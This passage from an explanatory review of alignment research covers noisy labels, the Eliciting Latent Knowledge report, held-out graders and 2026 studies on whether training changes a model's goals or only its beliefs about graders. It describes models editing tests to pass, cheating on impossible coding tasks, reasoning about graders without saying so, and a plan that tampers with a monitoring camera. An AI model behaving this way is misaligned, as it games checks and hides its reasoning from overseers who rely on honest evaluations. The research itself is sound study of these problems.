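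Later outcomes can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. If a program passes its tests and then fails after a month of use, the failure provides a better label for the original answer. But the developer has to wait for the failure, someone has to bear the damage, and the failure may have a cause other than the answer. Graders may also misjudge outcomes. The people in the vault example already judge plans by their outcomes, but they see those outcomes through a camera that the plan may have tampered with.

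A more accurate grader would reduce the reward for pursuing the proxy across the whole dataset. Christiano and colleagues propose training an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, and leaving a case unlabelled if the person becomes unsure. This removes cases that favour the proxy but adds none that count against it. They also suggest searching for the few examples that most influence the reporter, then discarding them or labelling them more carefully.

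"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" estimates that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, the remaining error rate in the labels may have to be well below one in 10,000. The report still considers wrong labels a less fundamental problem than inductive bias, because even if every label were right, training could produce a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a human would answer.

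Using several graders can also help. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes testing models on held-out proxies as well as held-out examples. For instance, a developer could train a program-writing model on one set of tests, then evaluate it with reviewers whose judgements were not used in training. This would show whether the model relies on quirks of the tests, but not whether it relies on mistakes that the reviewers share with the tests.

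*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares reward models and language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs of answers, in which the harmful answer was marked as better. The harmful preference spread much further in the reward models, so a small number of bad labels could damage a grader that is itself a model and that a developer relies on to correct other labels.

### Does training change the goal or only the model's beliefs?

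*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, warns that training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards. Suppose an improved grader catches a model editing its tests and penalises it. The model could learn that it shouldn't cheat, or only that this grader checks for edited tests. Both lessons fit the new label equally well. A model that learned only the second might cheat again wherever it expected no such check.

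There is some evidence for this. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They also report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders internally without saying so, and did this more as training went on. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

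OpenAI's work on beneficial behaviour is more encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 independent evaluations, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, though it did significantly worse on three.

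In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A model that had learned only what graders approve of in conversations about health would probably not cheat less at programming. But the model might have learned that graders approve of honesty in general, and then behaved honestly in any evaluation where it expected a grader.

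Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model that had earlier received beneficial training kept scoring better on alignment evaluations than the comparison model. This suggests that the earlier training had an effect that lasts when the reward changes, although the researchers say more work is needed to isolate the cause. A more direct test would measure the gap in the grader's favour before and after the beneficial training, to show whether the model's good behaviour still depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.
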